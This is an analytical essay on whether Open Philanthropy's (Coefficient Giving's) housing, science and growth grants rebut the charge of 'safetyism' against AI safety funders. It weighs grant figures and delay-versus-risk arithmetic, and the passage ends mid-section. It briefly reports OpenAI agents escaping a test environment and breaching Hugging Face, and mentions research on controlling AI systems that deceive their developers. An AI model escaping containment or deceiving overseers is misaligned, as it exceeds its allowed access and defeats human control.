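# Do Open Philanthropy's pro-growth grants answer the charge of safetyism?

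## What the safetyism charge says about Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors and directs their grants. It is among the largest funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It also funds campaigns to build more housing, scientific research and advocacy of faster economic growth. Critics in the technology industry accuse the funders of AI safety of "safetyism", which means treating safety as a value that nobody may trade against other goods. The organisation's defenders point to its grants for housing, science and growth. Critics have meant several different things by the charge, and whether these grants answer it depends on which meaning is intended.

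In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He called the network they funded the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) covered the dispute for *Fortune* in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. She said Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest of these donors.

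A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told *Fortune* that much of its work focused on technology and scientific progress because they "have drastically improved human well-being". The spokesperson said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage them.

Sacks had accused donors of buying a publicity campaign against one technology, and much of the reply was about technology in general. A donor could sincerely support vaccines and apartment blocks and still have paid for such a campaign. But Sacks's evidence was thin. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what effect American donors had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes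 about effective altruism and sympathises with it, told *Fortune* that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. He cited no survey, but if he is right, the donors' money can explain only part of the distrust.

Weiss-Blatt's figures are more useful because they show how much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. An earlier article, *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* (Weiss-Blatt, 2024), put the total at $1.6 billion and Open Philanthropy's share at about $780 million, or roughly half. Most of the rest was one cryptocurrency donation, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigned for a pause in AI development, converted into $665 million. The two funders have different policies. Roytburg also distinguishes groups that want heavy regulation or a pause from Open Philanthropy, which she describes as funding technical research on alignment (making AI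 systems pursue the goals that people intend). Weiss-Blatt names two YouTube channels, Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, that received about $11.8 million between them from Open Philanthropy. That is a substantial amount for public persuasion, if the grants paid for persuasion, but it is small compared with $780 million.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Sacks had left the White House and launched a political fundraising committee devoted to AI, and that he still blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' hostility. Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

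### The organisation and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of the money, but other donors contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and the organisation presented its new name, Coefficient Giving, as a sign of this wider work (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

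Open Philanthropy funds an unusually wide range of causes. In the essay announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) listed malaria, lead poisoning, the treatment of farm animals, defence against engineered pathogens, restrictive zoning and AI among the problems it works on. It has worked on AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It also describes itself as the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. In 2025 it launched a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, named partly after abundance, a political movement that wants more housing, energy and infrastructure and would remove the rules that block them.

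TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the organisation's giving for 2026 at about $2 billion. Roughly half is allocated to global health charities GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving calls this allocation a one-off surge, so an ordinary year at the present scale would be nearer $1 billion.

### From campus speech to AI

The word "safetyism" came to the AI debate from an argument about American schools and universities. In *The Safety Police*, Jonathan Haidt, a professor of ethical leadership at New York University, and Greg Lukianoff wrote about students who tried to disinvite speakers and judged speech by whether it made people feel safe. They define safetyism as a culture or belief system in which safety has become "a sacred value", so that people will not make the trade-offs that other practical and moral concerns demand. In their words,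 safety then "trumps everything else, no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

This definition is demanding because it covers only people who will not weigh the costs, and who therefore react to a remote or minor danger much as they would to a likely and serious one. Someone who has weighed the costs might still worry a great deal about a danger, or spend a great deal to prevent it, without being a safetyist.

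Haidt and Lukianoff also argue that protection can produce the weakness it is meant to prevent. In their view, children whom adults shield from every upset grow fragile, which seems to call for more shielding, and the cycle repeats. They compare this to peanut allergies, where keeping children away from peanuts turned out to be a main cause of the allergies.

Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber, a writer and technology founder, extended the term "safetyism" to AI in *Against Safetyism*. The online magazine *Pirate Wires* published the essay in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It opens with thought experiments then popular in discussions of AI catastrophe, such as the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that pursues a trivial goal with superhuman competence and destroys everything else in the process. Hobart and Huber (2023)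 object that such scenarios rest on doubtful assumptions: that engineers cannot build safety measures into these systems, that nobody can contain them, that natural selection will act on them as it does on animals, and that a superintelligent machine will invariably turn evil.

These objections concern the probability of the danger. They are reasonable to raise, but misjudging a probability doesn't make someone safetyist in Haidt and Lukianoff's sense. Mike Solana, the editor of *Pirate Wires*, was more careful in one respect. In his introduction, he called concern about AI justified in general, then suggested that safetyism might be more dangerous than any of the field's existential concerns.

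Hobart and Huber make that suggestion a thesis in *Boom* (2024), a book about why technological progress has slowed and how financial bubbles might revive it. They blame stagnation on "a rise in societal risk intolerance" (quoted in American Affairs' *It’s So Over, We’re So Back*). On page 13, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, they apply the diagnosis to AI. They write that safetyism has become so dominant in Silicon Valley that the preoccupation with alignment could hold back progress in AI and so become an existential risk itself. They group this with opposition to nuclear energy, the backlash against fracking, and the complaint that space exploration takes money from problems on Earth. As with the peanuts, the precaution becomes a hazard, but here the hazard is to a whole civilisation.

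The list matters to this argument because it presents worry about AI as one more symptom of a general condition. *On the Bubble* (2025), a favourable review from the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly describes fear of calamity, whether from killer robots or the climate, as having locked society into the status quo. The review in *American Affairs* is less favourable. It attributes the great advances of 1939 to 1970 to a combination of finance, talent, technology and government, with cultural appetite for risk as only one ingredient. If that is right, risk intolerance explains less of the stagnation than Hobart and Huber suppose, but AI safety funders could still be risk-intolerant.

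### Three claims inside the charge

Taken together, these critics make at least three separable claims about the people who fund AI safety:

- They dislike risk and technological progress in general.
- They refuse to trade safety against other goods.
- Whatever their attitude, their work on AI slows a technology of great value.

Critics and defenders both tend to switch between these without saying so. Each of these leads to different expectations of Open Philanthropy's grants.

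Hobart and Huber's list commits them to something like the charge that safetyists have a **general dislike of risk and progress**, and this does describe some people in the field. AI Frontiers' *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* observes that many parts of the AI safety community, though certainly not all, share an underlying belief that only top-down control can deal with sufficiently dangerous technology. If that kind of attitude governed Open Philanthropy, we would expect it to give little money for building or inventing things in every field, and perhaps to fund people who oppose power plants, housing and new medicines.

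Years of grants to remove obstacles to building and invention would count against the charge, particularly grants Open Philanthropy made before it faced such critics. Some of these grants are better evidence than others. New apartment blocks endanger hardly anyone, so a person who fears dangerous technology could still support zoning reform. Grants for technologies that could themselves do harm are a harder test. Open Philanthropy supported late-stage clinical trials of the R21 malaria vaccine and Nobel Prize-winning research that used AI to design proteins. The protein research is especially hard to reconcile with the charge because it combines AI with biotechnology, and the organisation regards both fields as sources of catastrophic risk.

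Safetyism in the original sense is a refusal to trade safety against other goods. Weiss-Blatt makes a version of this charge when she complains that the AI bills safety advocates support "don't consider tradeoffs". A funder that refused such trades would put safety first in all its spending, however small the danger or high the cost, and would press for strict safeguards in every field it worked in. The charge would be weakened if the funder spent money on growth or health that it could have spent on safety, turned down safety projects because they cost too much, or supported loosening protective rules because it thought the gains were worth some added danger.

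Coefficient Giving says it makes such comparisons all the time. It chooses causes by their importance, how little money others give them, and how much additional money could achieve. In its global health and wellbeing work, it tries to express the value of economic growth, new vaccines and reduced lead exposure in common terms so that it can compare them. It funds all of these alongside AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety overrides everything else.

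The growth grants show that Coefficient Giving makes trade-offs, but not how much of AI's benefit it would give up for a given reduction in AI's danger. For goals such as reducing the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, it says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less informative, and it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative judgement. The common terms it uses to compare growth and health therefore do not obviously extend to catastrophic risk. A critic could accept every housing grant as genuine and still say that the organisation treats safety as sacred only for AI. That would be a charge of selective precaution, which means demanding strong safeguards on one technology and speed in most others. Judging it requires comparing AI with those other technologies.

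Funding safety work also does not, by itself, show a refusal to make trade-offs. The Roots of Progress, a newsletter from the progress studies community (people who study and promote the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress), calls the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism a false dichotomy. It gives the example of nuclear power, where it considers containment units and other safety engineering good work. On this view, an engineer who makes reactors safer helps nuclear power advance.

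The claim that Open Philanthropy's grants slow a valuable technology doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. Hobart and Huber's warning about alignment could be right even if their diagnosis of society is wrong, and Sacks's complaint is also mostly about slowing the technology. To support the claim, a critic would need to find grants to groups that seek licences, limits on computing power or moratoria, and show that those groups succeeded and that useful systems arrived later or not at all as a result.

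The policy record is mixed and difficult to attribute to one funder. Weiss-Blatt's leading American example is SB-1047, a California bill that would have imposed strict liability provisions on AI developers. Groups with effective altruist backing supported it, but the governor vetoed it, so its enforcement could not have delayed AI development. Her European example, the European Union's AI Act, did become law, and its lead author later conceded that it may have set the bar too high. But Weiss-Blatt credits the Future of Life Institute, not Open Philanthropy, for the Act's coverage of general-purpose AI. *lukeprog's quick takes*, written by one of Open Philanthropy's AI grantmakers, gives the critics stronger evidence. It lists the draft code of practice under the Act and export controls on chips as arguable examples of concrete progress on worst-case risks. Export controls restrict who can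 buy the hardware that AI needs, partly to slow some developers.

The same list includes technical safety research, which need not slow AI developers. Coefficient Giving awarded about $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even when they try to deceive their developers. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate, as TNW reports. A company that can find out what went wrong may be able to deploy its next system sooner, or it may decide to wait. Evidence against the third claim would have to come from cases like this or show that the harms avoided were worth the delay.

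Pro-growth grants have almost no bearing on the charge that Open Philanthropy's AI safety work delays useful technology. If that work delayed a useful medical system by a year, new housing in California did not shorten the patients' wait. A growth grant could offset some of the delay if it sped up AI itself, for example by making it easier to build the power plants that data centres need. But to know how much it offset, one would still have to measure what the AI safety grants had done.

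## What the pro-growth grants paid for and how they were chosen

Open Philanthropy began funding housing reform in 2015, the year it took up AI safety. Many academics already believed that zoning raised the cost of housing, but almost nobody was organising to change it. Alexander Berger, then the programme officer for American policy and now the chief executive, made small grants to the California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund, to California YIMBY and to the first YIMBYtown conference. He recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy the young YIMBY movement's biggest funder.

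By March 2025 the housing grants came to almost $27 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). Grants for innovation policy, meaning changes to the rules and institutions that govern research, began in 2021 and had passed $20 million. Hobart and Huber published their essay on AI and safetyism in April 2023, so Open Philanthropy cannot have started either programme to answer them, although the large expansion came afterwards.

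That expansion was the Abundance and Growth Fund, which Open Philanthropy launched in March 2025 with a plan to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it, including Patrick Collison, who helped start the progress studies movement. Open Philanthropy said the fund would nearly triple its earlier commitments to these fields. Berger put Good Ventures' own pro-growth budget at about $15 million a year before the fund and about $20 million after it. The fund averages $40 million a year, so other donors supply $20 million of the roughly $25 million annual increase.

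Matt Clancy, an economist who had run the innovation policy programme, was the fund's interim leader before taking the job permanently in May 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) lists the areas he might add: energy infrastructure, health care, state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its policies) and economic dynamism (here, helping people move into jobs that suit them better). By January 2026 Coefficient Giving had separate staff leading housing, energy, innovation policy and state capacity, and an adviser on clinical trials. In July Caleb Watney took charge of both the fund and the organisation's work on American AI policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, one of the fund's main grantees.

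In January 2026 the team still described itself as a $120 million fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced much faster spending in 2026 and 2027 but gave no figure for pro-growth grants. The $120 million is therefore best read as a pledge running to early 2028, not as money grantees have already received.

*28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, by the Abundance and Growth Fund's team, explains why the team chose these areas. Slow government approval holds back apartment blocks, and the team thinks it holds back new drugs and advanced energy in a similar way, so a method that worked for housing might work elsewhere. The team also sees housing as a way to increase invention, because cities have long driven progress. People with a general dislike of technology would be unlikely to write this. It is weaker evidence that the organisation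 will give up safety for growth, since the fund aims to make clinical trials shorter and cheaper "without sacrificing health standards", an aim that someone who held safety sacred could share.

### City of Yes and the Institute for Progress

Open New York campaigns for more housing across New York. Open Philanthropy's *Open New York — General Support* reports a grant of $1 million in August 2021. Open Philanthropy gave the group more support in September 2022 and later another $2 million over two years. In December 2024, New York City adopted "City of Yes", its largest zoning reform since 1961. The reform reduces the parking that developers must provide, allows small additional homes on existing lots, and makes it easier to turn offices into housing. The city's planning department estimates that the reform will add 80,000 homes over 15 years, but policymakers think the city needs hundreds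 of thousands.

Open Philanthropy says that Open New York "helped pass" the reform, a modest and probably fair claim. But City of Yes was the mayor's proposal, and the 80,000 homes are a forecast for the whole package. We can't infer from either fact how many homes New York would have gained without Open New York.

The Institute for Progress is a think tank in Washington that works on high-skilled immigration, biotechnology and metascience, the study of how science is funded and conducted. Open Philanthropy first supported it in October 2021 and says it was one of the founding donors, although Coefficient Giving says Watney co-founded the institute in 2022. Open Philanthropy made three more grants in 2023, worth $9,341,660 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)*. That is equal to almost half of what Open Philanthropy had given for innovation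 policy by March 2025.

The result that Open Philanthropy cites most often for the institute is its partnership with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. Since 2023 they have tested new ways of funding research that is likely to fail but would matter a great deal if it succeeded. This directly addresses Open Philanthropy's earlier complaint that the NSF and the National Institutes of Health prefer safe, incremental projects and burden researchers with paperwork. But the partnership only runs experiments, and any resulting improvement in science would take years to appear.

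Coefficient Giving credits the institute with "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. An outside evaluation would be stronger evidence, because this praise comes from the announcement of Watney's appointment and Clancy is a senior fellow at the institute.

### What a home or a reform has to be worth

To compare homes, research and malaria nets in a common unit, the organisation assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, whatever they earn. As Coefficient Giving explains, a dollar is then worth 100 times more to someone with a hundredth of the income. This implies that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income.

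On the scale in use when the fund launched, giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year scores 1, and giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year scores 100. A grant had to score about 2,100 to meet the cost-effectiveness bar. A grant for zoning reform in a rich American city therefore had to do about 21 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to some of the poorest people in the world.

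Berger explained how a housing grant could do that when a member of the public asked whether the fund was cost-effective. Open Philanthropy valued one additional home in a highly constrained American city at just over $400,000. Most of that value came from lower carbon emissions and higher incomes, both for the people who move in and for other residents, and a small part came from the extra innovation that dense cities seem to produce. Dividing $400,000 by 2,100 gives about $190, which Berger rounded to $200, the most a grant may spend per additional home. Nobody can build a home for $200, so a grant can pass only by changing the rules under which other people build at their own expense.

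At $200 a home, a $1 million grant must yield 5,000 homes in expectation, or 6.25% of the City of Yes projection. It could do so by raising the whole reform's chance of passing by 6.25 percentage points, or by strengthening a reform that was going to pass anyway. The first Open New York grant and the later two-year grant total $3 million, which would require 15,000 homes, or nearly 19% of the projection. This would be harder to achieve if developers build less than the planning department expects, and easier if the group also wins reforms elsewhere in the state. These percentages do not look absurd for an active campaign group in a close political fight, but they would be far too high if the mayor already had the votes.

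By the same calculation, the whole housing programme would need to produce 135,000 homes for its $27 million. City of Yes could not supply that many even if Open Philanthropy's grantees deserved all the credit for it. SB 79, a 2025 California law that Berger also counts among the grantees' wins, might supply enough, since he says it will enable hundreds of thousands of homes. But SB 79 only permits those homes to be built, and California passed it after Open Philanthropy had added up the $27 million. An earlier version of the bar, at about 1,000, would have halved the number of homes required of the older grants, assuming the same value per home.

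It is harder for research funding to reach the bar. Clancy estimated that general funding for science scores between 50 and 330, depending on the model and on how much harm one expects new science to do. Open Philanthropy used 70 when it assessed innovation policy. That is a thirtieth of the bar, so the programme does not pay for ordinary research. It looks for grants that make other people's research spending more effective, and each dollar it grants has to do as much good as $30 of average research funding.

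For the Institute for Progress, thirtyfold leverage on $9.3 million means a benefit equal to about $280 million of research funding. Making an agency with a $9 billion annual research budget 1% more productive for three years would be worth about as much, $270 million. The case depends on whether a small group in Washington can make an agency of that size about 1% more productive, and on whether the improvement lasts.

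Clancy's range also reflects the sort of trade-off that a safetyist, in Haidt and Lukianoff's sense, refuses to make. He let the dangers of science lower his estimate of its value, and the estimate stayed well above zero.

### Doubts about the estimates

The launch drew sceptical questions, several from people who sympathise with the organisation. One reader objected that Open Philanthropy had given reasons why growth was a promising field, which any philanthropist can do for any field, but had published no estimate showing that it was a better use of money than the alternatives. Another found it hard to believe that a policy grant could be 30 times as good as paying for research directly. Berger agreed that thirtyfold leverage was a high bar and that scepticism was reasonable, but said the organisation thought it could sometimes reach it. He also said that a long internal report on the value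 of housing existed and that he would look into releasing it. Others asked why the fund concentrated on the United States, and a few suspected a political motive. On the choice of country, Berger said that frontier research eventually benefits everyone, though after delays of decades, and that the organisation discounts the benefits heavily because of those delays.

His reply was unusually open for a large foundation. He gave the value of a home and the bar a grant must clear, so an outsider can check the division. But he didn't say how many homes a particular grant will bring about, and each decision depends on that number.

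A year later, Coefficient Giving published *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), an online calculator that projects the economy over 300 years with and without a given policy. It then works out how much cash, paid today, would leave people as well off as the policy would. The fund uses a similar but not identical approach for its own grants.

Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* shows roughly where the large numbers come from. If income per person in the United States grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, and growth then returned to its usual pace, the extra 0.1% would be worth about $90 to each of 340 million people, or $30.6 billion. Later growth would build on the higher level, so the gain would recur every year and total $765 billion over the 25 years that the average American has left to work. Clancy then adds health. Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years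 annually, so a 5% faster rise for one year would add 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, per person. He values a year of life at $282,000, the low end of an official range, which makes those days worth $479 billion across the population. The income and health gains total about $1.2 trillion. The full model, which also accounts for discounting, population change and people not yet born, happens to give the same figure.

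With stakes this large, even a tiny effect is enough to justify a grant. A $10 million grant must produce about $21 billion in benefits to clear a bar of 2,100, ignoring differences in income among the people who gain. That is less than 2% of $1.2 trillion, so a 2% chance of causing Clancy's one-year boost would be enough. A 0.2% chance would fall far short, and no later measurement could tell the two chances apart. The calculator is a good argument that progress is valuable, which few of the critics in this dispute would deny, but the grantmaker still has to judge the effect of any given grant.

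### How the growth grants compare with AI giving

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has risen much faster than its spending on growth. The AI figures below come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, September 2026) and cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The global health figure comes from *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

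| Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Housing reform | 2015 to March 2025 | almost $27 million |
| Innovation policy | 2021 to March 2025 | over $20 million |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | three years from March 2025 | at least $120 million (pledge) |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2024 | $168 million |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2025 | $351 million |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | August 2026 alone | $352 million |
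| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2026 | over $1 billion (forecast) |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 2026 to 2028 | $4.5 billion (commitment) |

At $40 million a year, the growth fund is about a ninth of the AI total for 2025 and at most a twenty-fifth of the total expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed almost three times as much to AI as the growth fund will spend in three years. A single grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, could reach $160 million, more than the whole growth fund. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave to housing reform and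 innovation policy combined in the decade before the fund.

Coefficient Giving says in *Partner With Us* that it has given over $4 billion since 2014. The pro-growth grants up to March 2025 come to little more than 1% of that, and the fund's full pledge would raise the share to about 4%. Growth is a side interest for Coefficient Giving compared with AI.

The fund's small budget does not prove a weak commitment to growth. Coefficient Giving tries to divide its money so that the last dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another, and a field of small advocacy groups may run out of good grants early. But when Berger defended the fund, he said that the organisation had found more pro-growth grants that met its bar for funding than Good Ventures' earlier budget could cover. Open Philanthropy therefore left some of these grants unfunded for some time. The same may have been true of other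 areas, since Berger writes in his letter that funding still falls well short of the opportunities across all of them.

Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety. This global health funding is therefore better evidence on trade-offs than any of the growth grants. But funding bed nets and vaccinations does little to show enthusiasm for new technology, so the smaller growth programme is more relevant to the claim that the organisation dislikes progress.

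Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 estimate of AI safety funding does not belong in this comparison, because it includes projected money. A projection can include the conditional part of the Resolution grant before Resolution has met the conditions, and donors who have not yet given. Even the organisation has forecast its own giving badly. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. The organisation's figure of $1 billion for 2026 is also partly a forecast, so the totals for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 are safer to use.

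### Other funders of AI safety

Critics usually direct the charge at AI safety funders as a group. Besides Moskovitz, Weiss-Blatt's list of major donors, as reported in Fortune, includes Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy's housing grants don't show what these other donors think of progress.

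The main 2026 round of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. The listing on Granted AI, a site that collects funding opportunities, gives $10 million to $20 million for the Main track and describes its purpose as supporting fairness, freedom and other values essential to humanity's "survival and flourishing". No track is named for growth, but the wording is broad enough to include groups that work on housing or science policy. Only the fund's list of grants could show whether it has supported any. The Future of Life Institute's grants would need the same check. Its campaign for a pause in AI development makes it a more natural target for the charge of safetyism than Open Philanthropy.

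Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the money in Weiss-Blatt's 2024 count. A critic who says that AI safety funders in general oppose progress is therefore wrong about the largest one, or at least needs to explain its ten years of pro-growth grants. The critic could still be right about the funders who supplied the other half.

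## Whether caution about AI is a consistent exception

The charge of selective precaution is stronger than the claim that Open Philanthropy dislikes progress, and the grant record doesn't answer it, because a funder can support housing reform without becoming any less cautious. AI may turn out to be the largest source of growth this century. If so, a funder who wants speed in zoning, clinical trials and research funding but caution in AI would be cautious in the field where speed matters most, and that exception could outweigh everything else it supports.

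This argument is also a reconstruction from points made by critics of AI regulation. The critics discussed below do not mention Open Philanthropy's housing or science grants. The closest thing to a direct exchange is a 2024 dialogue, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, between Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk* magazine and sympathises with effective altruism, and Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress. Collier pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants for innovation policy and metascience as a sign that effective altruists see the value of progress. Crawford did not address the grants in his answer. He warned that effective altruists who neglect politics could become neo-Luddites "in practice and in effect", whatever they believe. He supports testing AI models before release and monitoring them afterwards, but opposes a new agency that must approve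 AI systems, or licences for chips and training runs.

### The nuclear precedent

*The Enemies of Progress* compares caution about AI to nuclear regulation in the 1970s. Activists then used fears of outmoded reactor designs to win a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they promised would provide sensible guardrails. According to the essay, it became a de facto ban that lasted 50 years, and people who now want to slow AI because of hypothetical disasters are repeating the mistake.

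"Ban" is an exaggeration, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors in Georgia in 2012 and both are now running. But few people in this dispute would defend how the United States regulated nuclear power. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* adds that delaying nuclear power did not reduce demand for electricity, so the country burned more coal. On that view, delaying AI also carries risks, and the post leaves open whether they are worse than the risks of going ahead.

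The analogy with nuclear power shows that a regulator can do great harm by ignoring benefits. In a comment on his Roots of Progress newsletter, Crawford specifically blames a review-and-approval system that had no incentive to balance benefits against costs. But the analogy doesn't show that AI's worst case resembles a reactor's. A meltdown damages a region, while the people who fund AI safety fear something that could kill or disempower everyone. The comparison is fair if they are wrong, but a critic has to argue separately that they are.

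Another version of the objection is that a narrow exception for AI cannot survive in politics. *The Dial of Progress*, from 2023, attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen the view that public debate has a single dial for progress, so any warning about AI also turns down support for housing and energy. The essay considers this partly true. But the strong form of the claim fits recent events badly, since New York City adopted the City of Yes housing reforms in 2024 and California passed SB 79, another housing reform, in 2025, both during a loud public argument about AI risk.

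### Berger and Oehlsen's reply

Open Philanthropy gave its own account of the exception in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025), by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen. They argue that philanthropy should pay for what markets and governments undersupply. One example is housing, because existing residents vote against new homes and the people who would move in can't vote there yet. Another is early research, because inventors capture little of the benefit. They cite an estimate that each dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society.

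AI looks different under the same test. Investors already fund more capable systems because they expect to profit. Safety benefits everyone, so no company can capture its full value, and competition pushes each company to skimp on it. Berger and Oehlsen expect the median outcome from AI to be positive, probably very positive. They still spend most of their AI money on the worst cases because those cases are so bad, markets neglect them, and Open Philanthropy is tiny compared with the AI industry.

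This is a good explanation of why the organisation does not subsidise AI companies, but a less convincing defence of grants for AI regulation. The housing programme relies on changing the rules for other people's spending, and a small funder could do the same with AI. If $1 million can help change a zoning code, it might also help pass a law that holds up billions of dollars of AI investment. Berger and Oehlsen therefore need their other premise, that a small share of new technologies could cause unprecedented catastrophes.

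They concede that safety rules can go too far and give three examples, which suggests that they don't treat safety as sacred. They say restrictions on nuclear energy are excessive today. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which Congress passed in response to pollution, now often delays or blocks clean energy projects. Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that vet research on human subjects, can hold up low-risk studies for months.

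But Berger and Oehlsen draw a different lesson from nuclear power. They blame the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island partly on poor operational safety, and say the public backlash then held the industry back for decades. They think neglecting safety early can kill a technology as surely as regulation can. Both accounts can be true, since bad accidents and bad regulation can both do damage, but they imply different advice for a young industry.

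The exception for AI isn't total either. Besides the protein-design research, Open Philanthropy has funded advocacy for high-skilled immigration so that productive democracies can attract AI talent. In October 2025 it changed the name of its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says the new name leaves room for work on AI's benefits, but that the programme's priorities have not changed and the "vast majority" of its funding still goes to preventing catastrophe.

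### One rule applied to housing and AI

The accelerationist essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the idea that AI needs a rule of its own. It argues that because experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, nobody should accept large sacrifices today for the sake of effects over billions of years. It also argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation. The loss to count would then be the eight billion people alive now, which one can compare with the lives that faster medical progress would save.

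On those terms the writer would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The writer estimates that the longer delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. This way of weighing delay against risk is useful, but the estimate is too high, because about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade, and AI would not prevent all of those deaths from the first day.

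The numbers in this example are invented. The rule is to delay a project for a year if the delay is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes. Delaying a housing reform does harm equivalent to 100 deaths and prevents no catastrophe. Delaying advanced AI causes 6 million deaths, a tenth of the world's annual total. An AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk by a tenth, whatever its size.

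| Project | Assumed chance of catastrophe | Lives the delay saves | Lives the delay costs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing reform | 0% | 0 | 100 | Go ahead |
| Advanced AI | 10% | 80 million | 6 million | Delay |
| Advanced AI | 1% | 8 million | 6 million | Delay, narrowly |
| Advanced AI | 0.5% | 4 million | 6 million | Go ahead |
| Advanced AI | 0.1% | 0.8 million | 6 million | Go ahead |

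The verdict on AI changes at 0.75%, where the delay prevents as many deaths as it causes. Someone can therefore use one rule to approve housing and restrain AI without being especially suspicious of AI, so doing both is not inconsistent in itself.

The flipping point depends heavily on the other assumptions. If a year of safety work removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would rise to 7.5%. If the loss included future generations and came to 80 billion lives, it would fall to 0.075%. Much of the disagreement is about these inputs. The accelerationist writer thinks that the chance of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong.

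Events up to late 2026 have strengthened both sides of the argument. AI systems now solve research problems that specialists had left open for years, so the benefits lost to delay are larger and less speculative. If a year's delay lost 12 million lives, the flipping point would double to 1.5%. However, the accelerationist writer also says that better medical AI would not be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing, because medicine needs factories, trials and distribution as well as discoveries. Research results therefore take more than a year to save patients.

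The same writer saw no empirical basis for thinking that current models were only pretending to behave well. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not prove that models were pretending, but it did show that containment can fail in practice, which some earlier critics had considered unlikely. The breach is better evidence for testing, monitoring and security, most of which Crawford already supports, than for a general halt. It could even support the accelerationists' case, since engineers learned about the weakness by running the agents.

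### Biology, where growth can also be dangerous

Open Philanthropy's support for metascience, unlike its housing grants, can show what the organization does when growth itself might cause a catastrophe. More effective research institutions would speed up biology, including discoveries that could help someone engineer a pandemic.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) examined whether faster science is worth that danger. He says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Matt Clancy whether science is good*, that the benefits seemed obvious to him at first, but he later decided it was a mistake to assume them.

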